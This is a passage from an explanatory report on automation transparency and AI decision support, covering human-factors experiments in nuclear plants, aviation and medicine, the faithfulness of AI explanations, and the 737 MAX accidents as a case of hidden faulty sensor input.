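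The first two experiments covered the automation of individual components, such as a controller that regulates one part of the plant or an interlock that blocks an unsafe command. Operators can easily overlook this automation because it works in the background. The fuller displays showed its activity next to the components on the screen, and the system announced some of its actions aloud. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review reports that with this added information, operators responded faster to disturbances, detected deviations in the plant better and found the task less complex. In the second experiment, situation awareness improved when the announcements included which equipment had failed and why.

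In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and started up the plant from cold. Extra displays showed which step it was on, what it had done and what it would do next. Without them, operators had to infer the automation's actions from the state of the plant. The extra displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or the crews' success in reaching their goals. Crews with these displays detected fewer plant deviations and checked system information less often.

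One plausible explanation is that the displays drew attention away from the plant. Crews given a list of completed steps may watch it instead of the temperatures and pressures from which they would otherwise have to infer the automation's progress, and the list can look normal while a pump is failing. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it can't establish which made the difference. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be careful about extending the principle from components to automation that takes over procedures.

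The safest conclusion for designers is that information about the automation belongs where operators already look. For example, a mark beside a valve that the system has just closed shows both the system's action and the state of the plant. A separate panel can give more detail, but operators have to look away from the plant displays to read it.

### An extra panel for pilots

The US Army's aeromedical laboratory also tested a separate panel with 24 army aviators. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave them four tasks to do at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and managing fuel. An automated system could take over some of the tasks when it estimated that the pilot was overloaded. In half the sessions, the panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act.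 In the other half, the pilots saw only the switches for the automation.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend doing without it in demanding phases of flight. Their published averages don't support this well. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean a higher workload, which makes a lower score better. The multitasking score was −0.62 or −0.64 without the panel and −0.76 or −0.83 with it, depending on who controlled the handover of tasks. This suggests that pilots multitasked better with the panel. With it, they also scored higher on questions about what would happen next, though lower on questions about what was going on.

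The direction of the main result is therefore in doubt, and the experiment is weak evidence either for or against such panels. It also tested a narrow kind of transparency. The panel showed why the automation offered to take over, but contained little to help a pilot check whether the automation was then tuning the right radio frequency.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Researchers have combined the single experiments in two meta-analyses, which point in different directions.

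The favourable paper, by Sargent and colleagues (2023), found that more transparency produced a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed, according to Pharmer and colleagues' summary. It also found that transparency increased people's situation awareness and their dependence on the automation. Wickens is a co-author of both papers.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which came from a doctoral project at the University of Toronto, Rajabiyazdi combined ten comparable studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves it on average. The slides of a 2023 talk, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, explain why only ten studies were combined. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but many reported their data incompletely or compared things too different to combine. For example, one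 experiment might add one kind of information to a display while another added four.

Rajabiyazdi's own experiment also found no evidence that showing a machine-learning model's rationale improved users' reliance on it or their performance. The users were 24 chemical engineering students who judged the condition of hydraulic parts with the model's help. They saw which measurements most influenced its output, the decision rules behind the output, or both.

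Failing to find an average benefit does not show that there is none, especially with only ten studies. At the time of the talk, Rajabiyazdi had not assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish successes more readily than failures. In either meta-analysis, that bias would tend to make transparency look better than it is.

The dispute may matter less to a designer than it seems. Transparency is a label for many different displays, and the average effect across them is a poor guide to the effect of any one. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that even experiments based on the SAT model put different information at the same level of the model, and judged it premature to call the model validated. Average accuracy can also rise a lot without operators catching any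 more errors, as redesign A shows. This is a serious possibility because Sargent and colleagues found that people also depend more on transparent automation.

### What students and simulators can show

Twelve of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used people without expertise in the task, mostly students or local residents. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers.

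Experiments on students are good at isolating a cause. Tatasciore and colleagues could show each student two displays, keep everything else constant and record 200 decisions per student. It would be hard to get that much time from 131 air traffic controllers. If students overlook a missing symbol on a graph, designers have good reason to check whether professionals overlook it too.

These experiments can't predict how many errors a professional would catch. The students had only the information on the screen. An experienced controller should have an advantage, because they can compare advice with years of similar traffic or with information from a telephone call that the system doesn't have. But the students expected errors, met one in every four missions and received feedback each time. A controller might work with a system for months before it makes a serious mistake, and may never learn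 that some of its advice was poor. If people check less when advice is usually right, as Gegoff and colleagues' results suggest, the laboratory's correct rejection rate of 72% could overestimate the rate in a control room.

Full simulators with professional crews come closer to real work, including its procedures, teamwork and competing tasks. They are expensive, so samples are small, and the displays being compared often differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature helped or harmed. Crews also know that something is likely to go wrong during the session, and a simulator cannot easily reproduce a long run of uneventful shifts with a system that has been right every time.

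## Do explanations help operators catch wrong advice?

Medical researchers have tested explanations on both practising clinicians and students, comparing how they act when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues) describes how an explanation is supposed to help a physician reject unsafe advice. The physician reads the explanation, either notices a flaw in it or finds nothing that would justify such unusual treatment, and then rejects the advice. This can go wrong at every step. The explanation may contain no sign of the error, or the physician may not read it or may not recognise the sign. Even a physician who sees the flaw may follow the advice.

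### The types of explanation

The clinical studies tested these types:

- **Feature importance** ranks the inputs that contributed most to the output, such as blood pressure first and heart rate second.
- **Heatmaps** colour the parts of an image that most affected the output.
- **Similar cases** are earlier images or patients that resemble the present one, shown with their known diagnoses.
- **Annotations** mark the values on a patient's chart that are relevant to their condition.
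- **Generated text** consists of reasons that a language model writes in ordinary sentences. Some systems instead cite passages from guidelines and textbooks.

Each type of explanation requires some interpretation. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which features in that part mattered. If the colour covers a whole mole, the physician can't tell whether the model relied on the edge or the pigment. With similar cases, the physician has to compare the images carefully. Generated text requires the least effort because it already connects the evidence to the conclusion.

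### Warning signs that clinicians missed

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure. A model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which showed that the model was using the wrong evidence.

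Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

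In one published example, the heatmap for a model's pneumonia rating highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, where low bone density indicates old age, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient, who did not have it. The heatmap only marked the bones, so clinicians had to work out for themselves that a model for detecting pneumonia should not depend on bones, and that this was a reason to disregard its rating.

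Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods found that annotations were no better at protecting people from a misleading prediction (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). In their experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. The four conditions were no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations on the patient's data, or both. Participants always had the vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10.

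Participants' concern ratings separated emergency patients from the others 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, the separation was 96% to 120% worse than without AI.

If participants without AI gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, an improvement of 60% would widen the gap from 4 points to 6.4. A decline of 100% would close the gap, so the ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. A decline of 120% would reverse it, and participants would worry slightly more about the patients who were not in danger. The published figures describe the algorithm's best and worst cases, so they don't show its effect on an average shift.

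Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. Rayo's explanation is that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Annotations alone also improved performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, but both effects were weaker. This may be because participants still had to reach their own conclusion.

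The misleading predictions also caused errors with some patients whom participants without AI assessed easily. Morey and colleagues found no sign that participants had stopped trying or had knowingly left the decision to the AI. They think the predictions changed how participants interpreted the patient's data. If so, telling nurses to remain careful would not help much. The evidence is mainly about students, though, because the study's 12 licensed nurses are too few to support separate conclusions about nurses.

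### Why intensive care physicians did better

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), physicians rejected most of the unsafe advice. The 38 intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation with four explanations on a large screen and could revise their doses.

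Festor and colleagues gave each physician six cases with invented recommendations. Two of the six were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Physicians were asked whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones.

The first figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to a rejection. Physicians neither stopped nor referred the remaining six or so unsafe recommendations. But comparing 92% with 29% is misleading, because physicians also asked for a senior opinion in 36% of the safe trials. The 29% is also hard to interpret. Medicine has no agreed correct dose for these patients, and the physicians' own first doses varied widely, so some may have had good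 reasons to refuse "safe" advice.

The explanations probably contributed little to this result. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. These physicians fixed their gaze on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, compared with 704 when it was safe), but mostly on the recommendation. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, and did not go back to the monitor or the chart to investigate.

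The study by Nagendran and colleagues is weak evidence about explanations in general. Physicians averaged 94 fixations per explanation when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. For a given patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a physician who studied them closely would have found no warning specific to the unsafe dose. The study therefore shows that experts can reject bad advice without much help from explanations, but not that a more informative explanation would fail.

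Several features of the study made errors easier to catch than in the nurses' experiment. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and a physician can compare a dose with the usual range, whereas nothing about a risk of 15% shows whether it is wrong. The physicians had already committed to a dose, so a large disagreement stood out. They were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients as they arrived. In every trial, the researchers also asked about stopping the advice, a prompt that a real screen might not include.

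The two studies also measured different things. A physician could stop an unsafe order and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues calculated what fraction of the way each physician moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. A partial shift like this would show up in the concern ratings from the nurses' experiment, but not in answers to a yes-or-no question about stopping the order.

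Colleagues could also weaken physicians' resistance to unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. Juniors also asked for senior help far more often than seniors did (70% against 28%), so a hospital that lets juniors use such a system needs to have senior help available.

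### The same explanation helps one clinician and hinders another

An average can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. They first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with 65 images at each stage. The explanation used heatmaps and parts of earlier images to show which features the model had identified as similar.

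The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement was not statistically significant. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

After the explanations appeared, six participants made smaller errors, by up to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. One participant, whose error grew by 4.4 days, had stopped looking at the algorithm's predictions and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The participant whose error grew most had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its answer.

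Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more, so these clinicians had some insight into their own performance. By contrast, the intensive care physicians' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how often they looked at them.

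The unfamiliar format may have been part of the problem. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, but this task asked them to judge age by eye. None had used heatmaps for image analysis before. One complained that the heatmaps and boxes often seemed unrelated to the image. Explanations based on measurements and anatomical landmarks might have produced more consistent results, but the study did not test them.

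The researchers counted reliance as appropriate if participants moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and did not move towards it otherwise. Participants relied on the model appropriately in 66% of cases without explanations and 69% with them, which was not a significant change. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly with explanations, but their trust in the model did not.

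### When an explanation persuades

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several explanations in one experiment. 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone who used the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

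| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With generated text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Generated text still gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the AI was right five times out of six.

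Xu and colleagues describe how the text misled people. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text described the mole's two halves as not matching. The mole was irregular, and asymmetry is a real criterion for melanoma, but the image was ambiguous and a reader without medical training could not know how much irregularity is normal.

The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph alone. Wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted it. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by much more than 11.5 percentage points even if they had followed all the wrong advice. The small effect could reflect strong resistance or low accuracy to begin with.

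In a comparison with 320 medical students on the same task, more of the students counted as "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. The comparison is inconclusive because someone who ignored the AI but did not know the disease would also get this label.

By the same measure, more participants were deferential if they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. Among the physicians, the increase was largest with generated text. This supports the idea that committing to a dose first helped the intensive care physicians, but the participants' final diagnoses were about equally accurate in either order.

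A better measure of resistance counts only cases where the clinician began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer.

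The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of the passages supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

This large difference comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more willing to see support in a passage and also more willing to switch. We can't tell from these cases how much of the harm the citations caused.

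The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. The model was right on 93% of questions when a majority of raters found at least one supportive passage, compared with 66% when they found none. Because supportive citations usually accompanied right answers, the exceptions were hard to catch. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the drug is the right choice for this patient.

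Other experiments suggest that people sometimes respond to the presence of an explanation more than to its content. Nagendran and colleagues cite one with non-clinicians, in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the explanation's quality made no apparent difference. Chanda and colleagues cite another in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random.

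*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, describes a more encouraging experiment, in which clinicians received both right and wrong recommendations. Explanations improved their overall performance, a measure that combined accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice. As with redesign A, a combined score can improve without operators catching more errors, so this result does not contradict the others.

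### Does the explanation reflect the computation?

An explanation can sound reasonable and still have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what caused the output. They can test this by changing the factor that the explanation names. For example, if an explanation attributes a diagnosis of melanoma to an irregular border, a researcher can smooth the border in the image and run the system again. If the diagnosis and its probability stay the same, the border was probably not the reason.

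Some systems are easier to explain faithfully than others. The sonographers' model compared parts of each image with parts of earlier images and added up the weighted similarities, so the comparisons on the screen were steps in its computation. They were still incomplete, because the screen had room for only a few. Nicolson and colleagues simplified the model until four comparisons accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, compared with 42% without the simplification.

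Heatmaps may not show how the model works, even though they appear to. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many methods produce explanations that do not depend on the underlying model. Such a map might highlight a sharp edge whether or not the model used it. An operator can't tell this from one map, so the developer has to test the method beforehand.

In the skin experiment, one model classified the image and a language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for the result, so the text could not have been a record of the classifier's computation. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V wrote arguments for the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A reader would naturally take the text for the classifier's own reasons, so an interface that uses this method should label the explanation as written by a second system.

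Having the same model give both the answer and its reasons doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the language model listed the passages it had used. But on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew the test, it scored only 1.4 percentage points higher with retrieved passages than without them, so it could probably have answered most of the questions from its training. A cited passage may therefore support an answer without being the reason the model chose it. It may also not support the answer at all, as the physicians judged only 61% of the individual passages supportive.

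The same caution applies when a language model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. These steps are also generated text. They may influence the answer, but an operator can't tell from reading them whether the answer would have been different without them. To find out, a researcher has to remove or change a step and see whether the answer changes.

Faithful explanations don't necessarily help operators catch errors. In the chest X-ray trial, the heatmaps showed that the biased model relied on signs of age, but clinicians still followed its advice. A developer with more time and hundreds of these maps might have found the pattern and withdrawn the model before any clinician used it. Such explanations may be more useful to developers than to busy physicians interpreting one map at a time.

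An explanation at the bedside also has to name something the clinician can check and would recognise as wrong. "Pneumonia likely, mainly because the patient is over 80" would probably raise more doubts than a collarbone highlighted in colour, although the trial did not test such a sentence. For cited passages, Chanda and colleagues propose warning the physician when the search for evidence was weak, and showing whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. They have not yet tested whether any of these measures would prevent the reversals they observed.

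## Which input data must the operator be able to see?

Advice can be wrong even when its explanation matches the system's computation exactly, because the computation may have started from a false measurement. Suppose the grid assistant recommends that generator 2 produce less because line 7 is overloaded. The sensor on line 7 may be stuck at a high value, in which case the calculation is correct but the line is not overloaded. Or the reading may be right, and the assistant's estimate of how much the generator affects that line is wrong.

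Whether the sensor has failed or the assistant has misjudged the generator, the screen shows the same recommendation, and the operator should refuse it. If the sensor has failed, they should then leave the grid alone and have the sensor checked. If the assistant has misjudged the generator, the overload is real and they need another remedy quickly. An operator who sees only the recommendation can't tell which has happened.

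In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) similarly distinguish automation anomalies, such as a software bug or an outdated algorithm, from data anomalies, which are unexpected patterns in the data. A data anomaly may be an error or the first sign of a real change. They argue that automation can't reliably detect when it doesn't match the world, so the display has to enable people to notice.

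### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after flight software called MCAS acted on false sensor readings. MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

The sensor measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle was already high. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were up and the angle measured by just one sensor exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds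 later.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US transport accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes the sequence of events in both accidents, based on the preliminary Indonesian and Ethiopian investigation reports. On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the left airspeed and altitude readings dropped below the right ones. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed.

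When the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not act. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The crew discussed the switches that cut off electric trim and appear to have used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorded data suggest that someone restored the electric trim about half a minute before impact, and MCAS acted once more.

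The crews could see and feel a shaking column, disagreeing speeds and altitudes, a moving trim wheel and a heavy nose, but it was much harder to see that a single false reading had caused them all. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesian investigators found that the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was not working. The Lion Air crew also could not infer the cause from what the automation did. The head of the Indonesian investigation, quoted in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, said that neither the flight manual nor crew training included information about MCAS. A crew that knew MCAS worked only with the flaps up would have had a reason to keep them extended.

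Boeing has said that the missing alert was not essential to flying the plane, and the aircraft's previous flight partly supports this. A different Lion Air crew had the same false reading and, without knowing the cause, cut off the electric trim and flew to their destination by trimming manually. But after landing, the captain could report only what the cockpit had shown, disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a pressure warning light. The report did not mention the angle-of-attack sensor, which was still giving a false reading on the next flight. So maintenance staff and the next crew also need to be able to see a faulty input.

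Hidden input was one of many factors. Bellamy (2019, *Aviation Today*) reports that the final Indonesian report lists 89 findings, including a misaligned sensor and failures in certification, training and pilot reporting, and names no single cause. The US House Transportation Committee notes in its final report on the aircraft that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS. Such a light would have shown the crew that MCAS was acting, but they would still have needed the sensor readings to know that its input was false.

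In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe call the accidents a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency" and look to them for lessons in designing and regulating nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems. Nuclear plants also contain many controllers that work in the background, and a controller that gets a false water level could drain a tank while every alarm indicates a different problem. The obvious precautions are to compare independent sensors, show the operator when they disagree, and display each reading next to the action it triggered.

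Developers should also test with a failing sensor. According to the NTSB, Boeing had test pilots respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator but did not simulate the sensor fault behind it, so the pilots never faced the shaking column and disagreement alerts that came with the fault. None of the three crews who had the fault in flight responded the way Boeing had assumed.

MCAS followed a simple rule, so a pilot who knew the rule and the sensor reading could have predicted what it would do, but a machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs in a way nobody can work out in their head. Seeing the inputs still lets an operator catch a false measurement, but it isn't enough to reveal a bad inference.

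### Who has which data

Operator and system rarely have the same information. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that displays show which data are available to both, to people only, to the automation only, and to neither. In an invented example with ordinary entries, a hospital system recommends a litre of fluid through a drip for a 70-year-old with a suspected infection and low blood pressure.

| Who has the data | Example | What the display can do |
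|---|---|---|
| Physician and system | Blood pressure of 88/50 and this morning's blood results | Show the values the system used and when staff took them |
| Physician only | The patient is breathless when lying flat, and a relative mentions a weak heart | State that the system receives no bedside observations, and let the physician add them |
| System only | Twelve hours of minute-by-minute readings that the monitor no longer shows | Draw the trend |
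| Neither | How well the heart is pumping, since nobody has done an ultrasound | Name the missing test and warn that its result could change the advice |

Extra fluid often helps a patient with a serious infection, but it can collect in the lungs if the heart is failing. In this case the system lacks the most important facts. A physician who knows they are missing can give less fluid or order an ultrasound first, but one who assumes the system has taken everything into account may set their own observations aside.

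The division also changes over time. A note that the physician types in becomes available to both the physician and the model only if the model can use it, a condition that is easy to miss. For example, the system may be able to open a hospital record that contains a five-year-old diagnosis of heart failure, but the model may not take that diagnosis as an input. "The system has access to the full record" would then be true but badly misleading. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore call for displays that compare the data the automation is using with the data that exist.

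They derived their advice from 120 articles and revised it after feedback from eight practitioners and then another thirteen, who used it to evaluate real technologies. This is a reasonable test of whether designers can apply the advice, but it doesn't show that operators make better decisions with displays that follow it. Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests in practice.

### What access involves

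The operator needs to see each value's source as well as the value itself. A blood pressure of "88/50" can come from a sensor inside an artery, a cuff or a nurse's manual entry, and these are prone to different errors. The operator should also be able to tell when a value was calculated rather than measured, as may happen when a grid assistant fills in the load on an unmetered line.

The age of input data matters more in some jobs than in others. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so a position that is 12 seconds old is off by 1.6 miles, about a third of the 5-mile separation that controllers must keep. A potassium level is still current after 12 seconds but may be useless after a day. If the display shows only a time stamp, the operator has to work out whether a value is too old for the decision, so it helps if the display marks values that are.

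Quality covers anything else that might make a reading untrustworthy, such as a sensor that is overdue for calibration, a value that hasn't changed for an hour when it should fluctuate, or two sensors that disagree. If two sensors disagree, the display should show both readings. Averaging the readings from the two 737 sensors would have produced a wrong value and hidden the fault.

Missing inputs are the easiest to overlook. Many models can't run with a gap in the data, so the software fills it, often with a typical value or the last known one. Suppose nobody has measured a patient's lactate, a substance that rises when tissues lack oxygen, and the software assumes a normal 1.2. The model then treats the patient as if the test had come back normal. Displaying "Lactate 1.2" would be false, and leaving lactate off the screen would let the physician assume that it doesn't matter. "Lactate not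 measured, 1.2 assumed" takes a second or two to read and shows the physician that a test may be needed.

The operator also has to know which factors the model never uses, such as planned maintenance or a patient's wishes. The list of these factors seldom changes, so training can cover most of it, and the screen can show a short reminder when one of them is likely to matter.

The case may fall outside the model's training data. The software can check whether each input is within the range of that data, but values that are each within range can still form a new combination. A second model can estimate how unusual the combination is, though it can be wrong too. It is safer to also show the operator a plain fact they can judge, such as "trained on adults; this patient is 15".

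One criterion in US rules for medical software is whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, which seems hard to do without most of these details. The two or three values that matter most should appear next to the recommendation, because the intensive care physicians in the simulated ward did not go back to the monitor or the chart when the advice was unsafe.

### Showing the physical limits of the process

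An operator who can see every input may still not notice that one is false. Ecological interface design is meant to make false inputs easier to notice. The designer works out which physical laws and limits govern a process and draws them on the display, so that a reading that breaks one of them looks wrong. Conventional control-room displays, called mimic displays, are diagrams of the pipes, pumps and valves with numbers beside them, and the operator has to remember how the numbers should relate.

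In a power grid, the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out, apart from small losses. Suppose 300 megawatts flow into substation 5, the meter on line 7 shows 180 flowing out, and the meters on the other lines show a total of 160. The outflow readings add up to 340 megawatts, so at least one meter is wrong. A list of loads would contain the same numbers, but the operator would see the conflict faster from two bars, one for inflow and one for outflow. If the assistant then recommended reducing output at generator 2, the operator would have a reason to check the meters before accepting.

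The same kind of check would have shown that the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft was wrong. When an aircraft flies with its wings level through still air, its angle of attack equals the angle of its nose above the horizon minus its angle of climb. If the nose is 15 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 8 degrees, the angle of attack is 7 degrees. For the sensor's reading of 74.5 degrees to be correct with the nose in the same position, the aircraft would have to be descending at almost 60 degrees.

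*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested the method with six licensed crews from a nuclear plant, in a simulator of an identical reactor. The study compared computer versions of the plant's original panels, an improved version with some added graphics and small trend charts, and ecological displays that showed, among other things, mass and energy flowing in and out. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern one operator per crew. Half of the scenarios involved faults covered by plant procedures, and the other half involved faults nobody had planned for. An expert scored how closely each operator's actions matched solutions that specialists had written in advance.

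The ecological displays had a marked advantage when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm of an unplanned fault. They made no difference in the other conditions, including when operators were fixing unplanned faults after the alarm. Lau and colleagues had correctly expected the benefit to be greatest for unplanned faults.

The experiment had only six operators, though they had the skills the job requires. They came from a plant whose original panels resembled one of the competing displays, and that familiarity should, if anything, have worked against the ecological displays. The bigger limitation here is that the experiment included no AI advice. It suggests that operators notice unexpected trouble earlier when they can see the physical balance of the plant, and a false sensor reading is one kind of unexpected trouble. Someone would still have to test whether operators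 would also reject a recommendation based on that reading.

The method also depends on knowing the equations that relate the measurements. Engineers know these well for power grids, reactors and aircraft. A patient's blood pressure, heart rate and urine output are also related, but how they are related varies so much between people that a display could show only a loose range.

### How much is too much?

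Operators of complex systems already have more data than they can read. The Spanish air traffic controllers, for example, wanted to hide most of their columns. The NTSB warns that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload, and the 737 crews had several at once. A separate alert for the sensors might have helped them, or it might have added to their workload.

Jalaeian and colleagues point out that software makes an inference when it filters out data it treats as irrelevant, and that this inference can mislead people as a recommendation can. They advise designers to organise data without reducing them, so that people can see the overall picture and the details together. This is difficult on a crowded screen, and designers still have to choose what appears first.

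One option is to give the most prominent place to inputs that could change the advice. Suppose the grid assistant recommends redispatch whenever it predicts a load above 100% of the limit, and its prediction can be off by 5 percentage points. If it predicts 103%, the true load might be 98%, so the display should show the measurements behind the prediction prominently. At 130%, an error of that size wouldn't change the advice, and the measurements can stay one click away. To find the inputs that matter, the software could vary each one within its normal error, rerun the calculation and list those that change the advice. Jalaeian and colleagues also suggest letting people change inputs, so a physician who distrusts the blood pressure cuff could enter a second reading and see whether the advice stays the same.

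This would not have caught the 737 fault, because the sensor's error was far larger than normal. To catch gross faults, the display needs to compare independent sources, which takes little of the operator's attention because the comparison can stay hidden until the sources disagree. When one fault sets off many alerts, the display should also group them under the probable cause. The NTSB report recommends something similar, diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and prioritize them.

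Context can also make a value quicker to interpret, even though it adds to the display. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of marathon runners, whose resting heart rates can be low enough to set off hospital alarms constantly. If the display shows the patient's usual rate next to the current one, a nurse can see at once that the alarm threshold is wrong for this person.

### When a language model leaves out a missing input

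The displays described so far take their inputs from fixed channels, so ordinary software can check whether each input has arrived. An assistant built on a language model may instead search for files and records itself and write up the result. The operator then learns that information is missing only if the write-up mentions it.

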